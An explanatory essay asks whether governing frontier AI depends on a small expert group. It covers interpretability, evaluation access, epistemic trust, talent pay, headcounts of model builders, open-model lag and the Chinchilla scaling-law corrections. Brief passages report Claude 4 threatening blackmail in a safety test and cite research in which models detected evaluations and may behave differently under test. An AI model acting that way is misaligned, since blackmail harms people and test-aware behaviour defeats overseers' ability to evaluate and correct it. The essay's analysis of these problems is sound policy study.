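# Do So Few People Understand Frontier AI That Governing It Depends on a Small Expert Group?

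## What the claim says and what counts as understanding

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models (which run ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, all made by American companies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) quotes the British government's 2023 definition, which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Which models count as frontier therefore changes over time, and someone who knew last year's best model well may know much less about this year's.

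Several governments now examine frontier AI models or make laws about them, and both tasks require people who understand the models. A common argument is that very few people do, that most of them work for the companies that build the models, and that governments must therefore rely on a small circle of experts.

### Two claims under one name

One version of the claim is that some people understand frontier AI, but only a few. The Blaze, an American news outlet, quotes the entrepreneur Naveen Rao saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models. His figure is an impression reported second-hand, not a count, but it is a clear example of the position.

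The other version is that nobody understands these systems at all. *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column from June 2025, said of large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that "the companies building them don't know exactly why or how they work". Two months earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had admitted in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

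People switch between the two versions without noticing, though they have different policy implications. If a couple of hundred people understand frontier models, a government should try to hire some of them, or at least consult them. If nobody does, hiring those same people won't provide the missing understanding, and the case for deferring to them is much weaker. Both versions can be true because "understand" means something different in each. Rao was talking about the ability to train a model, and Amodei about knowing why a trained model does what it does.

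The Axios column uses the word even more broadly, to cover why a model picks one word over another, why a model threatened blackmail in a safety test, and how powerful AI will be a year from now. Being unable to predict systems that do not exist yet is different from being unable to explain a system already running on one's own servers.

Amodei's claim is also narrower than it sounds when people repeat it. He writes that the makers lack an account "at a specific or precise level" of why a model makes its choices. In a footnote he compares AI models with economies, snowflakes and the developing brain, all of which people understand in principle but not in detail. He also has an interest in the matter, because he is arguing for more interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and he says openly that Anthropic hopes to turn such research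 into a commercial advantage. Still, a company seems unlikely to make up an admission that it doesn't know how its product works. According to Axios, none of the AI companies disputes the claim, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a meeting in Geneva in 2024 that his company had not solved interpretability either.

### How a model gets its behaviour

Ordinary software does what programmers wrote it to do. Amodei's example is a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver. The app does this because a programmer wrote that feature, and another programmer could find the lines of code responsible.

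A language model is made differently. Developers start with a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. At first those numbers are random and the output is gibberish. A training program gives the network some text, say "The capital of France is", and has it assign a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gives "Paris" a probability of one in a thousand. The program works out how each number contributed to that result and adjusts them all very slightly to make "Paris" a little more likely next time. It repeats this over a large part of the internet. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, or on problems with solutions that a computer can check. This turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions and carries out tasks.

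No one writes a rule for summarising a contract at any point in this process. Amodei explains that developers choose the network's general design, the broad type of data and the training procedure, and the mechanisms inside then form on their own. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers can change the data, train further, or put filters around the model, but they generally have to test the result to find out whether the change did what they wanted.

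The finished numbers are the model's *weights*, and they determine its behaviour. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and read every number in it, but reading them explains very little about how the model works. Amodei describes what is visible inside a model as "vast matrices of billions of numbers" that somehow perform its tasks. The problem therefore differs from a trade secret, where someone has the explanation and is withholding it.

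An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Lawmakers have relied heavily on evaluations, perhaps before the methods were ready. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared legal texts from the European Union, the United States and China with the technical research of the time. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Reuel and colleagues found no clear method for doing this both comprehensively and reliably, and no evaluations at all for many kinds of risk. The difficulty remains two years later. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from the speed of development and the cost of computing, while the models' abilities get harder to measure.

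An evaluator's findings also depend on *access*, meaning what the evaluator is allowed to use. With public access, an evaluator can type in questions as any customer would. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, not just what the company lets it do. Having the weights allows the evaluator to study the model's internal workings. Access to the training data helps because outsiders who can see only a model's answers have few ways of learning what went into it, as Reuel and colleagues point out. Internal records and conversations with staff can reveal what the company has already found out.

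### Three kinds of knowledge

One incident shows that "understand" can mean different things. While testing Claude 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave the model access to fictional emails, and it threatened to blackmail an engineer over a supposed affair. Anthropic published the result but, as Axios reported, could not fully explain it.

*Building knowledge* is the practical skill of training a frontier model, such as one as capable as Claude 4. Much of it is unpublished, and people acquire it by doing. A speaker in a ChinaTalk interview said outsiders would struggle to beat OpenAI's GPT-4 because so many things go into such a model that people discover them only through long experimentation.

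*Behavioural knowledge* is knowledge of what a model does, gained by testing it, such as whether and how often the model will threaten blackmail in a given situation. Someone who has never trained a network can acquire it if the company grants access. For some questions, such a person may even be the better judge. A virologist, for example, is better placed than a machine-learning engineer to say whether a model's answers about a virus are dangerous. Testing is weak at detecting deception. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit with asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, which may teach the questioner something but is not reliable.

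*Explanatory knowledge* would mean knowing why the model made the threat. An explanation could come from the model's internal workings or from a general theory of how such models behave. Researchers have traced some mechanisms inside models, but by Amodei's own estimate they have found only a small fraction of them. So Anthropic could build the model and observe the threat without having a full explanation for it. There are therefore at least three answers to how many people understand frontier AI, and we can infer little about the others from any one of them.

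### Trusting experts one cannot check

People normally rely on what others know. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) asked when this is rational. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a proposition *p*, and a layman, B, has none. B still has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*, because A has the training and has carried out the inquiry. Hardwig argues that B is then justified in believing *p*, even if B could never do the inquiry, judge its merits or follow A's explanation. A person who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because nobody could check it all in one lifetime.

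B's reasons support the view that A knows what he is talking about, but they add nothing to the case for *p* itself. Hardwig concludes that a chain of people trusting other people must end with somebody who has the evidence, though that can be a group. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig still thinks the result counts as known, if only by the group as a whole.

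This answers one worry about AI. If no single engineer grasps every part of training a frontier model, frontier AI is in the same position as particle physics, which people trust. The "nobody" version of the claim is harder to answer. If Amodei is right, even the people at the end of the chain of trust lack the evidence to explain why a model did something. Hardwig's argument gives a government good grounds to defer to those people on how to train a model, but none on why it behaves as it does.

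Hardwig also accepts that a layman may rationally refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test the argument directly and needn't care much about the motives behind it. This is a problem for AI governance because the people who know a model best tend to work for the company that sells it. An outsider can ask other experts about them, but then has to trust those experts too. When the experts disagree, Hardwig's layman has to suspend judgement or admit that he is picking a side without good grounds.

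Hardwig divides the world fairly sharply into experts and laymen. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans add a middle category, *interactional expertise*, which is the ability to discuss a field's work competently with the people who do it. They distinguish this from *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work itself. Collins is the model case of interactional expertise. According to a review of their book in American Scientist, he spent years studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, until he could pass for an expert when talking about the subject, although he could not run the experiments or work through the mathematics.

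Collins and Evans think people can have contributory expertise without a certificate. After radioactive fallout from Chernobyl landed on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, local farmers knew things about the sheep and rainwater there that the government's scientists did not. Collins and Evans think the two groups could have combined their knowledge if just one of them had learned to talk to the other, and that the scientists failed to do so. This is encouraging for a regulator, which does not need to be able to train a frontier model as long as some of its staff can question the people who do and can also bring in the virologists and security specialists.

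Tony Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, doubts that this will be enough. He rated six governance arrangements, ranging from sentencing software in American courts to AI companies' voluntary promises, on six criteria such as accountability and the power to correct a system. He argues that AI governance today relies on interactional expertise, which "starts to run out" with the most capable systems. The obstacle with sentencing software is secrecy, which a court could remove by ordering disclosure. But a frontier model may detect a test and behave differently, and Rost cites research in which models identified evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. Even an examiner with the weights and training logs might therefore not know what the model will do in ordinary use.

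Rost then argues that Hardwig's kind of trust breaks down completely here. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed signs an outsider can use to pick a trustworthy expert: performance against rivals, agreement among experts, past accuracy and freedom from conflicts of interest. These signs presuppose a community of comparable human experts, and a frontier AI system does not belong to one. That seems right about the system, but the claim about a small circle of experts concerns trust in people, and AI researchers do have rivals, track records and conflicts of interest that an outsider can look into. Rost also acknowledges that his evidence is thin. He was the only rater, he had six cases, and the arrangement that scored worst, the companies' voluntary promises, combines the most capable models with the weakest rules, so he cannot tell which of the two causes the poor result. He presents the pattern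 he found as a set of hypotheses.

### A test for expert dependence

Rare knowledge does not by itself give its owners power over a decision. A decision depends on a small group of experts only if three conditions hold together:

1. The knowledge is scarce.
2. The decision needs it.
3. Nobody else can check or replace the people who hold it.

In a burglary trial, a fingerprint examiner might testify that a mark on a window frame came from the defendant. Nobody on the jury can judge this. Cross-examination is of limited help, because on Hardwig's account only another expert can tell whether the lawyer's objection is good. Even so, the court does not depend on this examiner. Many other people can compare fingerprints, and the defence can give the mark to one of them, ideally someone who hasn't heard what the first examiner concluded. The verdict may not depend on the match either. If the defendant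 says that he cleaned the windows the week before, both sides can accept that the mark is his.

Now suppose that a laboratory has the only method for reading the mark, keeps it secret and has used up the sample, and that the prosecution has no other evidence. All three conditions then hold, so the laboratory in effect decides the verdict.

The case of COMPAS, the sentencing software in Rost's sample, lies somewhere between these two trials. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to rule on its use without being able to verify the method, which the company protected as a trade secret. Anyone with statistical training could have assessed the program if given access, so the obstacle was the law rather than a shortage of knowledge. Since the court could not check the experts, it made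 sentencing depend on them less. It allowed judges to keep using the scores, but required written warnings about their limits and barred judges from letting a score determine the sentence.

Governments can sometimes do the same with frontier models. Rost notes that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its internal architecture. But deciding that the system is safe to switch on again requires more knowledge, including at least behavioural knowledge. If the regulator fears that the model behaves well only when it detects a test, the decision also requires explanatory knowledge of a kind that nobody fully had when Amodei wrote.

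## The hiring contest and how many people can build a frontier model

Rao's "couple hundred people" have building knowledge, and in 2025 and 2026 AI companies competed for them with pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Pay is a poor measure of how many experts there are, so these sums don't establish that almost nobody else can do the work.

### What companies offered

For a May 2025 article reprinted in Gulf Times, Reuters interviewed a dozen people involved in recruiting AI researchers. Sources said top researchers at OpenAI regularly earned more than $10 million a year, and Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million. By comparison, top engineers at large technology companies earned about $540,000 on average, including shares. When a few OpenAI researchers showed interest in joining a startup run by the company's former chief scientist, OpenAI offered them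 $2 million each to stay, plus at least $20 million in extra shares.

Meta went much further that summer. IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*, citing the New York Times, reports that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, refused $125 million, then accepted a four-year package worth up to $250 million after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, got involved in person.

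The evidence for reported pay offers gets weaker as the sums get larger. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to the Chinese commentator Ning Mingliang (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (roughly, "the buyers' account books set the price of AI talent"), a co-founder of Anthropic confirmed that the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value at stake, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. Particle.news' *Meta Lands AI Prodigy for $250M as Top Researcher Rejects $1.5B Offer* reports an even larger sum, which Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous".

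Chinese pay figures are no more reliable. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts top pay at 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year. A few months earlier, Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, on the same hiring market, said that a handful of people at each company earned more than 100 million yuan.

### Why pay is weak evidence

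Suppose a company plans to spend $1 billion on computing power for its next model, and a researcher's advice would save 2% of it. The company could pay the researcher $10 million and still save $10 million. That payment doesn't show how many other people could have given the same advice. If there were thousands of them, and the company knew who they were, competition should lower the researcher's pay. But the company has to find them before the training run starts, and hiring someone who has already done the job is the safest way to avoid an expensive mistake.

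Ning adds that a buyer considers what it would lose if a rival hired the researcher. On this account, pay depends on how much cash buyers have and how much they worry about losing researchers to rivals, so it could fall sharply without anyone becoming less skilled.

Companies are also buying information. Wallstreetcn describes the contest as a way to acquire training "recipes", meaning the right model size, the right mix of data, and the many tricks a team found by trial and error. Some candidates reveal their employer's methods in job interviews. This information is expensive because companies keep it secret, and publishing it would lower the price even though nobody's ability would have changed.

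Employers also add to the shortage by keeping researchers from moving to rivals. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, June 2025) reported that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to contracts that barred them from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they left. These researchers kept their normal salaries and had no work to do.

High pay also extends well beyond a few stars. Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees, including managers and operational staff, received an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025. A few enormous awards may have raised that average, but counting experts by their pay would probably still give far too high a number at this one company. Companies pay training teams for knowing how to build models, so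 those salaries don't show how many people can test a model or explain its behaviour.

### The published estimates

Several people have guessed the number, including Rao, the sources who spoke to Reuters, the Euronews journalist Mealha in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, and York, a headhunter whom Wallstreetcn quotes. York's figure concerns *pre-training*, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a television interview, Altman gave by far the highest estimate. Ma (2025) wrote up the interview for Fortune in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*.

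| Who gave it | Estimate | Whom it counts | The speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sources to Reuters, May 2025 | A few dozen to about 1,000 | Researchers whose work can make or break a model | Many took part in the hiring market they were describing |
| Naveen Rao | A couple of hundred; in another version, fewer than 1,000 | People with the expertise to train cutting-edge models | He co-founded and sold a company that trained models |
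| Mealha, May 2026 | Perhaps a few hundred | People who can build frontier systems at scale | The article is about star salaries, and gives no source for the number |
| York, in Wallstreetcn, 2026 | 200 in China alone | People who can lead large-scale pre-training | Headhunters profit from scarcity |
| Sam Altman, in Ma, August 2025 | Probably tens or hundreds of thousands | People capable of the research that might lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability | Meta was trying to hire his staff |

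The low figures mostly describe people who have already done the work, while Altman meant people who could do it if someone found and hired them. So he and Rao could both be right. York's estimate is harder to reconcile with Rao's lower one. If 200 people in China can *lead* a large pre-training effort, almost certainly more than a couple of hundred people worldwide know how to take part in one.

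Altman's emphasis has also changed with his circumstances. In late 2023 he tweeted in praise of "10,000x" researchers, a play on the old idea that the best programmers are ten times as good as the average. By August 2025, when Meta was trying to hire his employees, he was saying that some companies had gone after "a few shiny names" and that the real pool was much larger. An employer whose staff are being recruited by a rival has good reason to want people to believe that, though this doesn't make it false.

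His view has some independent support. The White House Council of Economic Advisers pointed out in its January 2025 *AI Talent Report* that the number of AI workers is fixed only in the very short run, because people can train, immigrate or switch from other fields. American universities awarded 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but they awarded another 1,484 in computer science and thousands more in fields such as mathematics. According to Reuters, the data firm Zeki Data found that Anthropic had been hiring researchers with backgrounds in theoretical physics.

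But demand has grown faster than this supply. The Council of Economic Advisers found that advertisements for AI software jobs grew by about 32% a year from 2015 to 2022, compared with about 3% for the relevant doctorates. Most able people also lack experience directing a frontier training run. Very few companies own enough chips for one, as Wallstreetcn notes, and very few of their employees ever get to direct one. A gifted physicist cannot get this experience at a university, so the number of people who have it grows only as fast as companies let newcomers take part.

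### Counting names in technical reports

Some companies list the people who worked on a model, so we can make a rough count instead of relying on impressions. The most useful lists come from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model, in January 2025, upset assumptions about American superiority. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the contributors to DeepSeek's first five papers.

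DeepSeek named 197 people in its report on V3, the general-purpose model underneath R1. Of these, 148 worked in research and engineering, and most of the others prepared data or dealt with business and compliance. The R1 paper has 194 contributors, of whom DeepSeek labelled 18 as "core". Only 31 of the 223 people named across all five papers appeared on every one. OpenAI listed 265 authors in the system card for its o1 model. A system card describes a model and its safety tests, so some of those authors probably had no part in training it. If the proportion of technical staff was the same as for V3, about 199 of the 265 were researchers and engineers.

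These lists suggest that one company needs between 18 and 31 leading people and between 148 and 199 technical staff in all. The overall total depends on how many companies are included. A strict count might include five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A broader count could reach 20 by adding the dozen or so Chinese companies that, according to a recruiter cited by ChinaTechNews, can sustain heavy spending on pre-training, and perhaps three from elsewhere, such as Mistral in France.

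| | 5 companies | 20 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Leading people | 90 to 155 | 360 to 620 |
| All research and engineering staff | 740 to 995 | 2,960 to 3,980 |

The result is between about 90 and about 4,000 people. Most of the published guesses fall within this range, and they differ at least partly because the speakers use different criteria for whom to count. Altman's figure is far outside it, as one would expect from an estimate of potential.

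The calculation probably misses many people, because it leaves out everyone who has left these companies, and the American ones may well have larger teams than DeepSeek. It could also overcount, since someone who changes employer can appear on two lists and an author list may include people who did very little. DeepSeek's "core" label also doesn't show what those 18 people knew.

The idea of a small core has at least some outside support. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier companies, says that core modelling teams stay small as companies grow. A company can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but not to make the final decisions about a model's design and data, because those decisions have to fit together.

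None of the people in the table could build a frontier model alone. As with Hardwig's physicists, the knowledge belongs to a group. For a government that wants a second opinion, the number of teams therefore matters at least as much as the number of individuals. On these assumptions there are between five and 20 teams, and people who have left them may also be able to contribute.

### Where DeepSeek's people came from

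If only people at a few American companies knew how to build a frontier model, DeepSeek should have needed to hire from those companies. Zegart and Johnston checked this by looking up DeepSeek's authors in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, and found recorded affiliations for 201. More than half, 111, had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, most for just one year, and no single institution accounted for more than three of them.

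The OpenAlex data would miss someone who worked at an American AI company but published nothing there. They also show a few DeepSeek authors with current posts at places like Boston Children's Hospital, so OpenAlex has probably merged some of their records with those of other people with the same name. These mix-ups would give people foreign careers they never had, so the share trained entirely in China may be higher than the study found.

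Johnston and Zegart repeated the exercise for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after DeepSeek had published two more papers. In a little over a year, the pool of contributors had grown from 223 to 356 people, while the group appearing on every paper still had 31 members. Of the 271 contributors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

This is good evidence that a team can learn how to build frontier models without training at an American frontier company. It doesn't show that the team acquired all of that knowledge, or that it did so without learning from American models.

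### How far behind the others are

Many of the companies trying to catch up with the leaders release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The lag between these models and the best closed ones roughly indicates how long the leaders' advantage lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with an index that combines many test scores. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

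Other measurements give a longer lag. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured how many months passed between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. The lag was four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers of open models train on the public questions, deliberately or not, or tune their models to do well on them. The results on private questions may exaggerate the lag a little, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting services, which sometimes degrade their performance.

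CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, saw a similar difference when it examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. The model looked about two months behind American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own tests. It scored 90% on a well-known set of public science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 44% on a private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, which makes it less likely that the American agency picked them to make a Chinese model look worse.

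The lag also varies with the type of work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. By any of these measures, the followers are months behind rather than many years. A government could therefore find people able to build something comparable to last year's best model at several companies, in at least two countries. Fewer people can build this year's best model, and some of what they know about it will not be available elsewhere.

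### Catching up by copying

A trailing developer could catch up with the leader by working out its methods or copying its results. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways to catch up.

1. **Innovation.** The follower invents better methods of its own. DeepSeek has done this with a new model design and a new training algorithm.
2. **Replication.** The follower reconstructs a method from public hints and a good deal of experimentation. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors built similar models within months.
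3. **Distillation.** The follower collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this with Claude.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is the strongest reason not to take a small gap as proof of independent knowledge. When developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, it scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The developers didn't need to rediscover how to produce R1's reasoning. But a much smaller model trained in the same way scored only 28.9%, and Epoch AI argues that a company wanting broad reasoning ability probably still has to run its own large-scale training by trial and error. Such a company would need people who know how to run that training.

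Replicating a result shows more skill, though less than producing it first. *Tülu 3*, a training project at the American research institute Ai2, had more than 20 authors, and much of their effort went into finding out what worked. Now that the methods are public, Interconnects estimates that two to four engineers could apply them.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main model team within a year, and that about 30 of them joined its competitor Tencent. According to figures Ning cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, and the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years. Most of these people would not count as leaders of a frontier project, but with this much turnover, a company can't expect to keep its methods secret for long.

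A follower's lag doesn't measure knowledge alone, because a team may know how to build a better model but lack the chips. Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Copying matters less for the question of expert dependence than it does commercially, because a team that can reproduce another company's result, even with hints, can also judge whether that company's account of its methods is plausible. So the followers weaken the third condition for expert dependence, that nobody else can check or replace the experts. They would help less with the newest model, whose methods they haven't yet worked out, and as competitors they have interests of their own.

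### Whether automation changes the count

All these estimates assume that people do the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the system being assessed helped produce the measurement. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic also sells Claude, so an impressive number is good advertising. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it measures a share of the work, not of the knowledge. Claude could lead many routine experiments while the same few people decide which experiments are worth running.

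An AI system that can train models could increase or reduce the number of experts. It might help a less experienced team do what only a veteran team can do today. It could also let a company manage with fewer researchers, and some practical knowledge might then exist only in the system's records. An outside examiner would need access to those records, because interviewing the staff would no longer be enough.

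In April 2026 Epoch AI described the research gains from AI as perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Frontier companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research than their competitors can. If that lets them pull further ahead, fewer teams will be able to build a frontier model, even if the number of people with the talent keeps growing.

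## Scaling laws and how much of the knowledge is empirical

Before training a frontier model, a company has to decide how large to make it and how much text to train it on. It can usually afford only one training run of that size, so it first trains many small models and uses the results to predict how a large one will turn out. The prediction relies on a *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and computing power.

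Scaling laws are central to knowing how to build frontier AI. Developers published the early ones in some detail, and outsiders have checked them, so they are a good case for judging how much of this knowledge comes from theory and how much from measurement.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Working at DeepMind, they trained over 400 language models with up to about 16 billion parameters each. (*Parameters* here means the same as weights.) They then fitted this formula to the results:

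L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the model's average error when it predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. An error of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 13.5%, and lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted value is 1.69.
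- A (406.4) and α (0.34) determine how the error falls as the model grows.
- B (410.7) and β (0.28) do the same for data.

Doubling the model's size cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by about 18%. Both terms keep shrinking, but each further reduction of the same amount requires a larger increase in model size or data.

Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computing power. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a larger model has to make do with less text. DeepMind had spent about 5.76 × 10²³ operations on an earlier model, Gopher. Dividing by 6 leaves 9.6 × 10²² for N × D. Here is what the formula predicts for four ways of spending that budget, using the fitted values before Hoffmann and colleagues rounded them for print (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849, E = 1.6934):

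| Parameters | Tokens the budget allows | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 1.940 |
| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.918 |
| 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.922 |
| 280 billion (Gopher's size) | 0.34 trillion | 1.959 |

The smallest model in the table is too small to benefit fully from so much text, and the largest is trained on too little text for its size. For a budget of C operations, calculus shows that the best N is exactly G × (C/6)ᵃ, where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB) raised to the power 1/(α+β). In this example a is 0.456 and G is 1.30, so the best model has about 40 billion parameters.

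Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best model size in two other ways, and both estimates were somewhat larger. They chose 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, for a model they called Chinchilla. It took about as much computing power to train as Gopher and was a quarter of the size, but it did better on almost every test.

### Why an earlier law gave different advice

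Two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had also fitted curves to many training runs. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and one was Dario Amodei. They concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. The Chinchilla result implies that both should grow about 3.2 times.

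Developers followed the earlier advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher 280 billion, but each was trained on only 300 billion tokens, less than two per parameter. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, say the mistake led to the inefficient use of "vast amounts of compute".

It took another two years to find out why the two laws disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all its runs, so the learning rate was not lowered in time for the shorter ones, and their errors looked too high.

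Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the Kaplan result, then corrected one thing at a time and tracked the exponent a, which measures how quickly the best model size grows with the compute budget. Kaplan's uncorrected value was 0.88 (0.73 after an adjustment), and Chinchilla's was 0.5.

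| Correction, added to those above it | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| None (reproduction of Kaplan's result) | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Count the computation in the network's last layer | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from a low value | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the other training settings for each model size | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The learning-rate schedule made little difference. In the last step, Porian and colleagues stopped gradually lowering the learning rate and still got the Chinchilla exponent. Pearce and Song also rejected the original explanation. They found that Kaplan's team had left out of its count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of very small models. When they simulated the Chinchilla formula with Kaplan's way of counting parameters and his model sizes, they got exponents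 of 0.74 to 0.78.

The two explanations overlap because both involve computation that matters in small models but hardly at all in large ones. The Kaplan law described small models fairly well but became a worse guide as developers applied it to bigger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style survey, still gives a version of the discredited explanation.

### An error that outsiders found in a graph

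The Chinchilla formula also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) tried to repeat the fit without the original data. They reconstructed data from one of the original paper's graphs, where each dot's position gave a model's size and computing budget and its colour gave the error. They recovered 245 training runs and dropped five outliers before refitting.

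Their fit gave different values, especially for the data term, where B was 2085 instead of 411 and β was 0.37 instead of 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues had also published an implausibly narrow range for the exponent a, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have needed around 600,000 training runs. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors then confirmed that the problems arose because the team had averaged a quantity it should have summed, which made its fitting software stop too early. Rounding β for print added further error. For Gopher's compute budget, the printed values give an optimal model size of about 32 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion before rounding.

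With the corrected values, the answer is about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind had built. The published formula implied 60 to 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for the model that made the formula famous. The refit showed that 20 was about right.

The practical advice survived because the team had estimated it in three ways and then tested it by building a model, and because moderate mistakes about size raise the error only slightly. In the corrected formula, a 40-billion-parameter model has an error of 1.978 at this budget, and the best possible model has 1.974. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the sizes listed for the Chinchilla models were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio of 20 came out the same whichever sizes they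 used.

Outsiders can check some scaling laws without being able to train a frontier model, so this work doesn't depend entirely on the leading laboratories' own experts. Four outsiders corrected a leading laboratory's result using a graph in a PDF. Porian and colleagues, most of them at universities, settled the disagreement with Kaplan's law using models of less than a billion parameters. Both groups needed published results, which are often incomplete. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found analysis code for only 19 of the 42 papers it checked. The largest companies' newest scaling data are mostly private, so outsiders can't check them in the same way.

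### How far a fitted curve can reach

A curve that fits all the measurements can still be wrong beyond their range. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit curves to four published sets of training results, including one from Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other curves of the same form that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data. There, the predicted computing power needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves.

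Some of that spread comes from poor fitting, which better software can correct. But even on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the best possible fit that differed by a factor of about 75. A 300-fold extension is not unrealistic, since one of the three Chinchilla estimates came from runs that used less than 1/190 of Gopher's compute budget.

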